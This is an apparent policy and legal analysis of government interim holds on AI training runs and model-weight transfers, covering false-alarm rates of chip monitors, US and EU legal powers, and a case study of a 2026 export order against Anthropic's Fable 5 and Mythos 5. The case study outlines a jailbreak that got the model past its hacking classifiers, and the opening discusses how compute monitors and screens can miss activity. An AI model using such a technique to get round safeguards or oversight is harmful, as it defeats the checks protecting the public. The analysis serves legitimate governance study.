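Kimpson's test included too little active work to show that false alarms are rare. The chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours of declared work. There were no false alarms during those 28 minutes of inference, but the true rate could still have been as high as 6.3 an hour. This limit comes from a rough rule that if something has not happened in a given number of hours, its hourly rate at 95% confidence could be as high as 3 divided by that number. To show that the rate was below one false alarm per 1,000 hours, an inspector would have to watch innocent work for about 3,000 hours without seeing one. Even at that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips could produce 100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before acting.

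Testing a chip for 3,000 hours is practical, but there are far fewer very large training runs to test a screen on. Suppose 40 take place each year and all are harmless. By the same rule, showing that a screen wrongly flags fewer than 1% of them would require 300 runs without a mistake, which would take seven and a half years. By then developers would probably be using different chips and training methods, so the early results would no longer apply to current runs.

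Measuring how many dangerous runs a screen catches is harder still, because it requires a sample of dangerous runs, and the rarer they are, the smaller that sample will be. If there had been three and the screen had caught all of them, its true catch rate could still be as low as 37%.

Holds also make it harder to learn how often the flags are wrong. If officials stop a training run and the developer abandons it, nobody learns whether the finished model would have been dangerous, so neither side can prove whether the hold was justified. The same is true of a weight transfer that never takes place. An authority that held every suspicious run could go years without clear evidence that its suspicions were usually wrong.

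Officials could partly remedy this by letting some borderline training runs continue under close observation and recording what happened, although doing the same with an irreversible weight transfer would be reckless. They could also write down their estimate of the danger before each hold, then record whether the hold ended because the suspicion was mistaken, the developer fixed something, or time ran out. That would at least avoid the confusion in the British figures.

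Auditing a random sample of unflagged activity could reveal what the screen misses, but only slowly. In the example at the start, the 9,891 unflagged events include one harmful one, so an audit of 100 of them would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

Test cases are probably more useful. An inspector could ask a cooperating company to run undeclared training, or to send a harmless file disguised as model weights, and see whether anyone noticed. Such tests could measure how often the screen catches known tricks without waiting for a real attack. They could not measure how many real developers are attempting something dangerous, which also affects the share of flags that are correct.

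## Which legal powers allow a hold

Congress does not seem to have written a law for interim holds on AI, so an American official who wants to order one has to rely on powers over exports or foreign investment. The European Union can order urgent interim measures against companies that provide AI models, and its export law allows a short customs hold. Several of these powers can apply to a transfer of weights, at least when the weights cross a border, but none clearly applies to a training run by an American company in the United States.

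| Power | Trigger | Standard of proof | Maximum length | Who decides | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter (US) | An export may serve a weapons programme or foreign military intelligence | "Unacceptable risk", for military intelligence | None set | Commerce Department | Transfers abroad or to foreign nationals; no domestic run |
| Interim control on emerging technology (US) | Agencies have identified the technology as essential to national security | None for the particular export | None set | Commerce Secretary | Transfers abroad or to foreign nationals; no domestic run |
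| Temporary denial order (US) | Imminent violation of export rules | Reason to believe the order is needed | 180 days, renewable repeatedly | Assistant Secretary of Commerce | Transfers that export rules already restrict; no domestic run |
| Suspension of a foreign investment (US) | A deal under review | The deal "may pose a risk" | Length of the review and investigation | Committee chaired by the Treasury | Transfers that are part of the deal; no run as such |
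| Article 93 request (EU) | A restriction is necessary and appropriate | No separate standard | None set | European Commission | Models on the EU market; probably no run before release |
| Urgent interim measure (EU) | Risk of serious damage | Apparent infringement | None set | European Commission | Models on or entering the EU market; probably no run before release |
| Customs suspension (EU) | Doubt about an export authorisation | Grounds for suspicion | 10 working days, or 30 in exceptional cases | National authorities | Physical drives; no run |

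### Is-informed letters

The Commerce Department can require a licence for one company's exports by sending it a letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that this power covers activities Commerce finds may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has used the power fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and has often followed a letter with a broader public restriction.

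Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a related power in section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user in a country such as China or Russia.

Commerce can act quickly by sending a letter. It does not have to publish the letter or accuse the company of anything. But the letter has no expiry date, whereas a true interim hold would lapse unless the examiners acted to extend it.

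The trigger also fits AI awkwardly, because it depends on who will use the item and for what. A transfer to a Chinese military laboratory would easily meet the trigger. If the recipient is a friendly company with poor security, Commerce might argue that a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights, but that argument would cover almost any badly guarded data centre. A transfer to a criminal gang that wants to rob banks might fall outside both powers, however capable the model.

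A hold under the export rules also requires that those rules cover weights. According to Mayer Brown, the statute defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of a commodity, software or other technology. A lawyer could argue that weights meet this definition because they are necessary to use the software that runs them. The AI Diffusion Rule made this argument unnecessary for certain weights by giving them their own classification, but Commerce has now repealed the rule. Commerce would still have a better case for controlling weights than for controlling remote access, because a weight transfer gives the recipient the weights themselves.

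### Interim controls on emerging technology

Section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, directs the Commerce Secretary to control exports of certain new technologies. It allows "interim controls", such as telling one person that an export needs a licence, and sets no date by which an interim control must end or be replaced by a published rule.

The Secretary's power applies only to technology that agencies have identified as essential to national security, in a process led by the President. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. They must also give the public notice and a chance to comment.

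Read literally, the section does not let an official restrict a worrying model the day after noticing it, unless the agencies have already identified that kind of technology. Commerce might answer that interim controls exist for emergencies and that waiting for public comments would defeat their purpose. That is a reasonable criticism of how Congress designed the section, but the text gives it only weak support as an interpretation.

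The agencies could avoid the problem by identifying the weights of models with particular dangerous abilities and taking comments in advance. They would then only have to send the letter when someone flagged a transfer. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category of its export list, once it knew which technical features concerned it. Every developer could then see what the control covered, but the control would require licences for a whole class of models, whether or not anyone suspected a particular transfer.

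Section 4817 also requires Commerce to report to Congress at least every 180 days on its actions under the section. The report comes too late to help a company whose transfer Commerce has stopped, but it could show Congress how often Commerce uses the power.

### Temporary denial orders

A temporary denial order bars a named person or company from exporting. *Temporary denials*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks the Assistant Secretary for an order to prevent an imminent violation of the export rules. The company does not take part at this stage and may first learn of the case when it receives the order.

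A violation counts as "imminent" here if BIS shows either that it is about to happen or just that it is likely at some point. To show that it is likely, BIS may point to past conduct that was significant, deliberate, covert or likely to recur, rather than a technical slip. BIS does not have to know when the next violation would occur.

An official could use such an order against a developer that had secretly sent weights to a prohibited recipient and seemed ready to do it again. The Assistant Secretary may withdraw all or some of a company's export privileges, so the order could cover only the developer's weights.

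However, the order is available only if the transfer would break some other rule. Now that Commerce has removed the classification for weights, many dangerous transfers may break no export rule. Commerce could solve this problem by sending an is-informed letter first. If the developer seemed likely to ignore the letter, BIS could then show that a violation was imminent.

The first order can last up to 180 days, about six times as long as a 29-day training run. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may ask for another 180 days if it applies at least 20 days before the order expires. In 2023 BIS added the option of renewing an order for up to a year, but only for a pattern of repeated or continuing apparent violations (Bureau of Industry and Security 2023). The company can oppose a renewal in writing until seven days before the order expires, and the Assistant Secretary must hold a hearing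 if the company asks for one.

The regulation does not limit the number of renewals, so a temporary order has no effective maximum length. Commerce first issued a 180-day order against Mahan Airways, an Iranian airline, in March 2008. It was still renewing the order 16 years later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 decision. Mahan is not a typical exporter, and Commerce found that its apparent violations had continued.

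A company can also appeal at any time, but the order stays in force during the appeal. An administrative law judge has 10 working days to recommend a decision, and the Under Secretary of Commerce then has five more to accept, change or reject it. An appeal therefore takes about three weeks, and the Under Secretary's decision is final within the department.

These orders also imply more blame than an interim hold should. Commerce publishes them, partly so that other companies will stop dealing with the one named, and each order must describe the violation Commerce expects. A developer whose transfer merely looked unusual would struggle to repair its reputation afterward.

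If a company already has permission to export, Commerce has the gentler option of suspending it, since the eCFR's *Protective administrative measures* makes all licences and licence exceptions subject to suspension. If the AI Diffusion Rule had survived, Commerce could have suspended a developer's use of the exception for friendly countries. But there is now no general licence requirement for weights, so most developers have no licence for Commerce to suspend.

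### Suspending a foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. Section 4565 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code allows the Committee to suspend a proposed or pending deal that "may pose a risk to the national security" while it reviews or investigates the deal. It must base the suspension on an analysis of the threat, the vulnerabilities and the consequences.

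The review lasts 45 days, or 30 if the companies file a short declaration, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An investigation may follow, and the President then has 15 days to announce a decision. To block a deal permanently, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might take action that threatens national security, and judge that most other laws are inadequate to address the threat.

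Longer restrictions therefore require stronger evidence, much as in the British system for suspicious payments. A risk is enough for the suspension, which ends when the inquiry does, but a permanent prohibition requires credible evidence. Of the American powers, this suspension is probably the best model for an interim hold.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can suspend a foreign company's purchase of an American developer if the purchase would give the buyer control of the developer's weights. If the purchase has already closed, CFIUS can impose interim conditions to reduce the risk, perhaps including a ban on sending weights to the new owner. But CFIUS would normally have nothing to review if a developer simply sold a copy of its model to a foreign customer, because the developer would not have sold a stake in its business. Suspending a purchase also would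 not stop the developer from training.

### Why a domestic training run escapes

Section 4817 covers exports, re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. An American company that trains a model in Texas for its own use does none of these, even if the training run uses more than 10²⁶ operations and produces a highly dangerous model.

Renting the chips does not change this, because Commerce earlier advised that the export rules do not cover computing capacity. WilmerHale treats the November rule as a significant exception to that advice, but the exception concerns foreign data centres and customers from restricted countries.

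Export law can restrict domestic training only indirectly, through its rules on foreign staff. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered the company's own foreign employees. If half the engineers on a training run were foreign nationals, a letter that barred them from the weights might halt the run, but a developer with enough American engineers could continue. The effect would therefore depend on the staff's nationality, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

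Export law normally doesn't cover weight transfers inside the United States, for the same reason. For example, it normally can't be used to stop a developer in California from sending its weights to a company in Ohio with poor security, unless a foreign national gets access.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order on frontier AI, signed on 2 June 2026, deals with models nearly ready for release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

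The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered. The developer may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) says earlier drafts reportedly had a 90-day window, and describes the shorter period as a compromise between officials worried about security and those opposed to regulation.

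None of this gives anyone the power to order a hold. The order expressly rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing or advance approval of new models. A developer can decline to take part, or take part and still release its model on day 31. If the government found something alarming on day 25, it would need another power to stop the release, most likely an is-informed letter. The order could still lead to flags, since testers with early access may find dangers that an outsider would miss.

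The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official would not detail its contents. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials had told a handful of companies it would not be released publicly. Some in the industry worried that other companies would stay out because they did not know what they would be joining. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

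### Whether the framework is unofficial licensing

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". In *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026), Conner also called it a de facto licensing system and listed, among other unknowns, which models it covers and who may see the framework. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) more cautiously describes the order as "voluntary in form".

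The voluntary review is arguably a form of licensing, because a developer that declines it risks being compelled. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce sent the letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models, so developers now know that the government has a compulsory alternative. The government also decides which models need special treatment, using a test the public cannot see, and helps choose the first users. Mondaq notes that the order contains no criteria for that choice.

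At least one other company has changed a release at the government's request. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June the company launched its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company called this a "short-term step" towards a wider release within weeks. It may have agreed because it feared receiving a letter, shared the government's concern, or wanted good relations with the government as an important customer.

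There are also good reasons not to compare the order to licensing. An applicant for a licence cannot proceed without an answer, whereas the order gives the government a window of at most 30 days and no right to refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, which suggests that participation is voluntary. It also suggests that Congress consider how the suspension of Anthropic's models affects companies' compliance with the order.

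"Unofficial licensing" seems a fair description of how the framework may feel to a large developer, but it overstates the framework's legal force. The test will be what happens to a company that refuses, and no such case seems to have become public. The secrecy is harder to defend, because a small developer may not know which models the government expects to see. Under an ordinary licensing system, it could at least read the rules.

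The dispute matters less for interim holds, because even a compulsory version of this framework would delay a model's release, which happens after the training run is over.

### State laws

State law does not appear to fill the gap. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and allows the state's attorney general to seek penalties for violations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar. These duties can alert the state to a possible problem, but they do not authorize anyone to stop a training run on suspicion.

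*Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), a broader survey by Slaughter and May with lawyers from Cravath, Swaine & Moore, lists California and New York among the states with risk-based AI rules and mentions Illinois's rules on AI in hiring. It describes no state power to halt training or a weight transfer. Bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act would create a power of this kind, but they have not been enacted.

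### The EU's power to evaluate and restrict models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate such a model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, the Commission may demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers on which the model runs. It may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and for further access. It may also require the company to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did.

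This power gives examiners more to inspect than any American power discussed here. Access to the weights lets evaluators test the model itself instead of relying on the developer's account.

*Article 93*, in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, allows the Commission to ask a company to take measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". The Commission may also ask a company to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. That request must be necessary and appropriate, but it does not require an evaluation. Before making any request, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the company, and it can make commitments offered there binding.

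This "request" is stronger than the word suggests, since a company that refuses can face a fine under Article 101. But an evaluation followed by a dialogue could easily finish too late to stop the release.

The July regulation offers a quicker route, because the Commission may order interim measures before it opens any proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can keep a model off the market on a "prima facie" finding of infringement, meaning that on a first look at the evidence the company appears to have broken the Act. This is the clearest hold in any of these laws, and the regulation sets no maximum length for it.

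Because the finding concerns an infringement, the Commission might be unable to use this route against a company that built something dangerous while following every rule.

### Defence rights and reach in Europe

A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The March draft would have allowed as little as 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The answer may run to 50 pages, plus annexes. The company can see the documents the Commission relied on, though it may need outside lawyers to read the confidential parts.

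These rights come too late for a company under an interim measure. The Commission can order the measure before proceedings open, but the company can see the Commission's file only after preliminary findings have been issued. So the regulation gives the company no set time to answer an interim measure and no right to see the evidence behind it. General principles of EU law may give it more protection, but a company trying to launch a product next week would want to know exactly what protection it has.

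A developer might also challenge the Commission's authority to create the measure. The regulation is based on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which concern the arrangements for evaluations and fines. The developer could argue that a power to keep its model off the market is more than a procedural detail. The Commission would probably answer that Article 93 already allows it to seek the same result.

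Neither Article 93 nor the interim measure fits a training run well. Article 93's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model all concern its availability. The regulation gives keeping a model off the market as one example of an interim measure, so the Commission could argue that pausing a run is another. That argument would be strongest if the company were further training a model already on sale in Europe. A company training its first model in Texas may not yet be a "provider" under the Act.

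The Commission's power also covers some weight transfers better than others. The Commission could probably block the publication of weights in Europe, since that would make the model available there. It would struggle to stop a developer from moving a copy between its own data centres. It would also struggle to use this power against theft, because a thief does not place the model on the market.

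### Customs suspension

The EU's export law, Regulation 2021/821, covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. It lets a member state stop an authorised export from leaving if it suspects that officials lacked relevant information when they authorised it, or that circumstances have changed since. The member state must consult the authority that granted the authorisation, which has 10 working days to reply, or 30 in exceptional circumstances. If that authority confirms the authorisation or does not reply in time, the member state must release the items.

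Automatic release puts pressure on the officials instead of the exporter, which makes this suspension much closer to a true interim hold than the 180-day American order. The suspension is less useful for weights, because customs officers can stop a drive at an airport but not an electronic transfer, which doesn't go through customs. It also applies only to exports that have an authorisation, so it can't stop weights that never needed one.

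### What new legislation would have to add

The largest gap in these powers is over domestic training runs. Export law applies only when something or someone foreign is involved, so Congress would have to create a power based on the danger of the run itself. For a stop of a day or two, Congress could borrow the investment law's standard, "may pose a risk". That standard is too loose for a longer hold, because almost any large run may pose some risk and a mistaken hold is expensive. A hold on a training run generally needs stronger evidence than a hold on a weight transfer, so a single standard for both would probably be too strict for transfers or too lax for runs.

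The law should cover some weight transfers within the United States, but narrow coverage would be enough. Companies move copies between approved data centres every day, and few of those transfers should concern the government. A law could cover transfers to a new recipient that has failed a security check, whether the recipient is in the United States or abroad. Open release would need separate rules because it raises free speech questions.

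Time limits need the most careful drafting. Of the powers described here, only the EU customs suspension has a short limit and lets the activity proceed automatically when it expires. A statute for AI could copy that rule and add a power to inspect the model, like the Commission's, since officials could do little in ten days without one.

Legislation would also have to require advance notice of transfers to new recipients and of large training runs, because officials would otherwise often learn of a transfer too late to stop it. This requirement would apply to many harmless projects and would be the only part of the law most developers ever encountered.

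## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department combined two of these powers, the is-informed letter and the interim control on emerging technology, and Anthropic switched off its two most capable models within hours. The controls lasted 18 days and restricted who could use the models, so the episode is only indirect evidence about holds on weight transfers and training runs. Still, it seems to show more than any other case about how a government might stop an AI company on suspicion.

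### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did. It released Fable 5 to everyone else, with smaller AI systems called classifiers that checked users' requests and the model's answers and blocked anything that looked like help with hacking. As a safety margin, Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too.

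Before the launch, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

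Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, were testing Fable 5. They found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards), and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

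The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and Commerce set a 90-minute deadline. Its letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any country or transfer it to any "foreign person" anywhere. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Someone living in the United States on a work visa counts as a foreign person, so the order covered some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

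### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. The talks had reached an impasse by 16 June, according to Herrera and Nolan, but Commerce later eased the controls in two further letters.

| Date of letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Duration and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person | Licence needed for any foreign person | Until further notice |
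| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own | Commerce may change the list at any time |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed | Commerce may reimpose the controls |

Anthropic announced on 30 June that the controls had ended that day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes a letter from Lutnick, also dated 30 June, that withdrew the licence requirement for both models. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick also wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

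Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releasing these and future models. Lutnick could restore the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners would get Mythos 5, so officials kept some influence over access after they stopped requiring a licence.

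Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the jailbreak technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

### Two accounts of the risk

The public learned the government's account mainly from David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of advisers on science and technology. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes his post on X, which he based on conversations with people inside and outside government. According to Sacks, the jailbreak defeated the safeguards that separated Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable, Amodei refused, and Commerce then acted "reluctantly". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls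 on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort".

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already publicly known. In a fuller account on 30 June, the company added that Fable had once also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

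Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model.

These tests are the best public evidence in the dispute. If their results are accurate, Amazon's report does not show that Fable gave attackers an ability they lacked. But Anthropic ran the tests itself while trying to get its product back on sale, and outsiders cannot repeat them because neither company seems to have published the report. The tests also do not show what a skilled attacker might have achieved by using the technique on harder targets.

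Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement applied to the old safeguards, the case for the order looks much weaker. However, this is Anthropic's account of the centre's view, and Lutnick's public statement contained no technical findings.

It is also unclear whether officials objected before the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Both accounts may be true if the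 two sources were describing different agencies.

The government may also have acted because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, attributes this account to a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The suspicion would help explain why Commerce restricted Mythos as well as Fable, but no public evidence shows whether it was correct.

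Some of Anthropic's defenders suspected that the order was revenge. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. This suggests that officials' concerns went beyond Anthropic, though they made a request of OpenAI rather than issuing an order.

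### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Under US export rules, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export". The legal dispute is over whether answering a customer's question over the internet releases the model.

Commerce's earlier advice suggests that it does not. Mayer Brown cite three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the position that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, and Commerce still had them on its website when it sent the letter. An agency may change its advice, but Anthropic could reasonably object to learning of the change from a letter that threatened prosecution.

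Harvard Law Review also compares Fable to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot read. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, although a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. A Fable user likewise never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Commerce also explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

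Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If a foreign laboratory can imitate much of what Fable does this way, access may be nearly as good as a copy. Anthropic itself has complained that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review argues that distillation, like reverse engineering, is slow and laborious. If object code doesn't count as a release just because it can be reverse engineered, it argues, an answer shouldn't count as one just because it can be used for distillation. The analogy is persuasive but imperfect, because a distilled model can be useful without reproducing the original. Even so, the risk of distillation is a much better reason to limit customers who send millions of questions than to ban a tourist who sends one.

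Rozenshtein suggests that Commerce could also argue that individual answers are controlled technology. The rules define technology broadly enough that an answer might qualify, for instance if it contained information necessary to develop controlled hacking software. Anthropic would clearly have released the answer, since the user would have it on screen. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves, and most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with controlled items.

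Harvard Law Review also considers a defence for Anthropic, an exemption for software that a company has already made widely available. But Anthropic's main argument is that users never receive the model, which makes it difficult to claim that the company has distributed it to the public.

A control on weight transfers would have a stronger legal basis, and Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control. But a control on weights alone would not have affected Fable's ordinary users, since the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. It would mainly have affected foreign employees, perhaps including researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

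Rozenshtein thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework, but Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". They may disagree partly because Rozenshtein wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter showed that Lutnick had relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to restrict every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown call a restriction that broad on those grounds "without precedent", although they think the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for its concern.

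### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington, DC, on 23 June. Some of its programmers were Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction. Anthropic was not a party to the lawsuit.

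Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". That may be an exaggeration, since Fable had been on sale for only three days when it became unavailable, and Anthropic's older models still worked. But Legion also argued that a company can't regain the competitive position it loses during a suspension, which is more plausible in such a fast-moving business.

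Legion dropped the case once access returned. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge ruled on that question or on whether remote access is an export.

### Customers, defenders and foreign governments

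Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what the shutdown cost. Anthropic described Fable as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure does not measure how many depended on it or could easily use something else.

Organisations using Mythos 5 to defend computer systems lost it for at least two weeks. Mythos had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to InfoQ (2026). More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The letter is good evidence that defenders valued the models, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak was harmless, because many signatories had probably not seen Amazon's report.

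The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangers, lost access to the two models while evaluating them. The order interrupted some of the work that might have shown how serious the problem was.

Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. The European Commission warned that the controls should not be discriminatory, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It is too early to tell whether allies will respond by buying models from elsewhere, but if they do, the United States will have less influence over the next dangerous model.

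The partial release on 26 June also drew complaints, because the government had approved a list of who could use Mythos 5. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

### The order as an interim hold

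The order worked much as an interim hold should in three respects. Commerce acted on a suspicion, without finding that Anthropic had broken a rule. It moved quickly, sending the letter about a day after Jassy spoke with Bessent. It also narrowed the order after two weeks, when it had evidence that some uses were safe enough.

Commerce did not publicly explain the order at the time, and customers could read the letter only after Bloomberg obtained a copy. As of 12 June, even Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak from the government.

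The order went far beyond its stated reason. Lutnick cited the risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get the models, but he also restricted British government testers and Canadian programmers. The jailbreak also does little to explain the restriction on Mythos 5, because that model's vetted users already had access to abilities that Fable's safeguards blocked. If officials suspected that one organisation had let a Chinese group gain access, they could have asked Anthropic to cut off that organisation. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it had cut off a telecommunications company a few weeks earlier.

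The letter had no end date, and the government published no criteria for lifting the control. The nearest thing to them was a post by Sacks, who hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue and the government would then lift the control. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current models. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick which criteria he would use to restore access, who would decide and when (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

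In the end Anthropic blocked one technique and made promises about its future models. Those promises may well be useful, but they cover much more than the jailbreak, and a company whose main product is offline is in a poor position to refuse. A fixed end date would have put some of the pressure on the officials.

Whether the order passes the expected-cost rule depends mostly on q, the share of the harm that it could avert. If other models could do everything in Amazon's report, q was close to zero, and the order was a mistake even if attackers were certain to try the technique. If the technique could have unlocked Mythos's full abilities, a stop of a few days would be easy to defend. Officials first asked for a milder remedy, if Sacks is right. But a 90-minute deadline is too short for a company to train and test a new classifier, though it is long enough to switch a model off.

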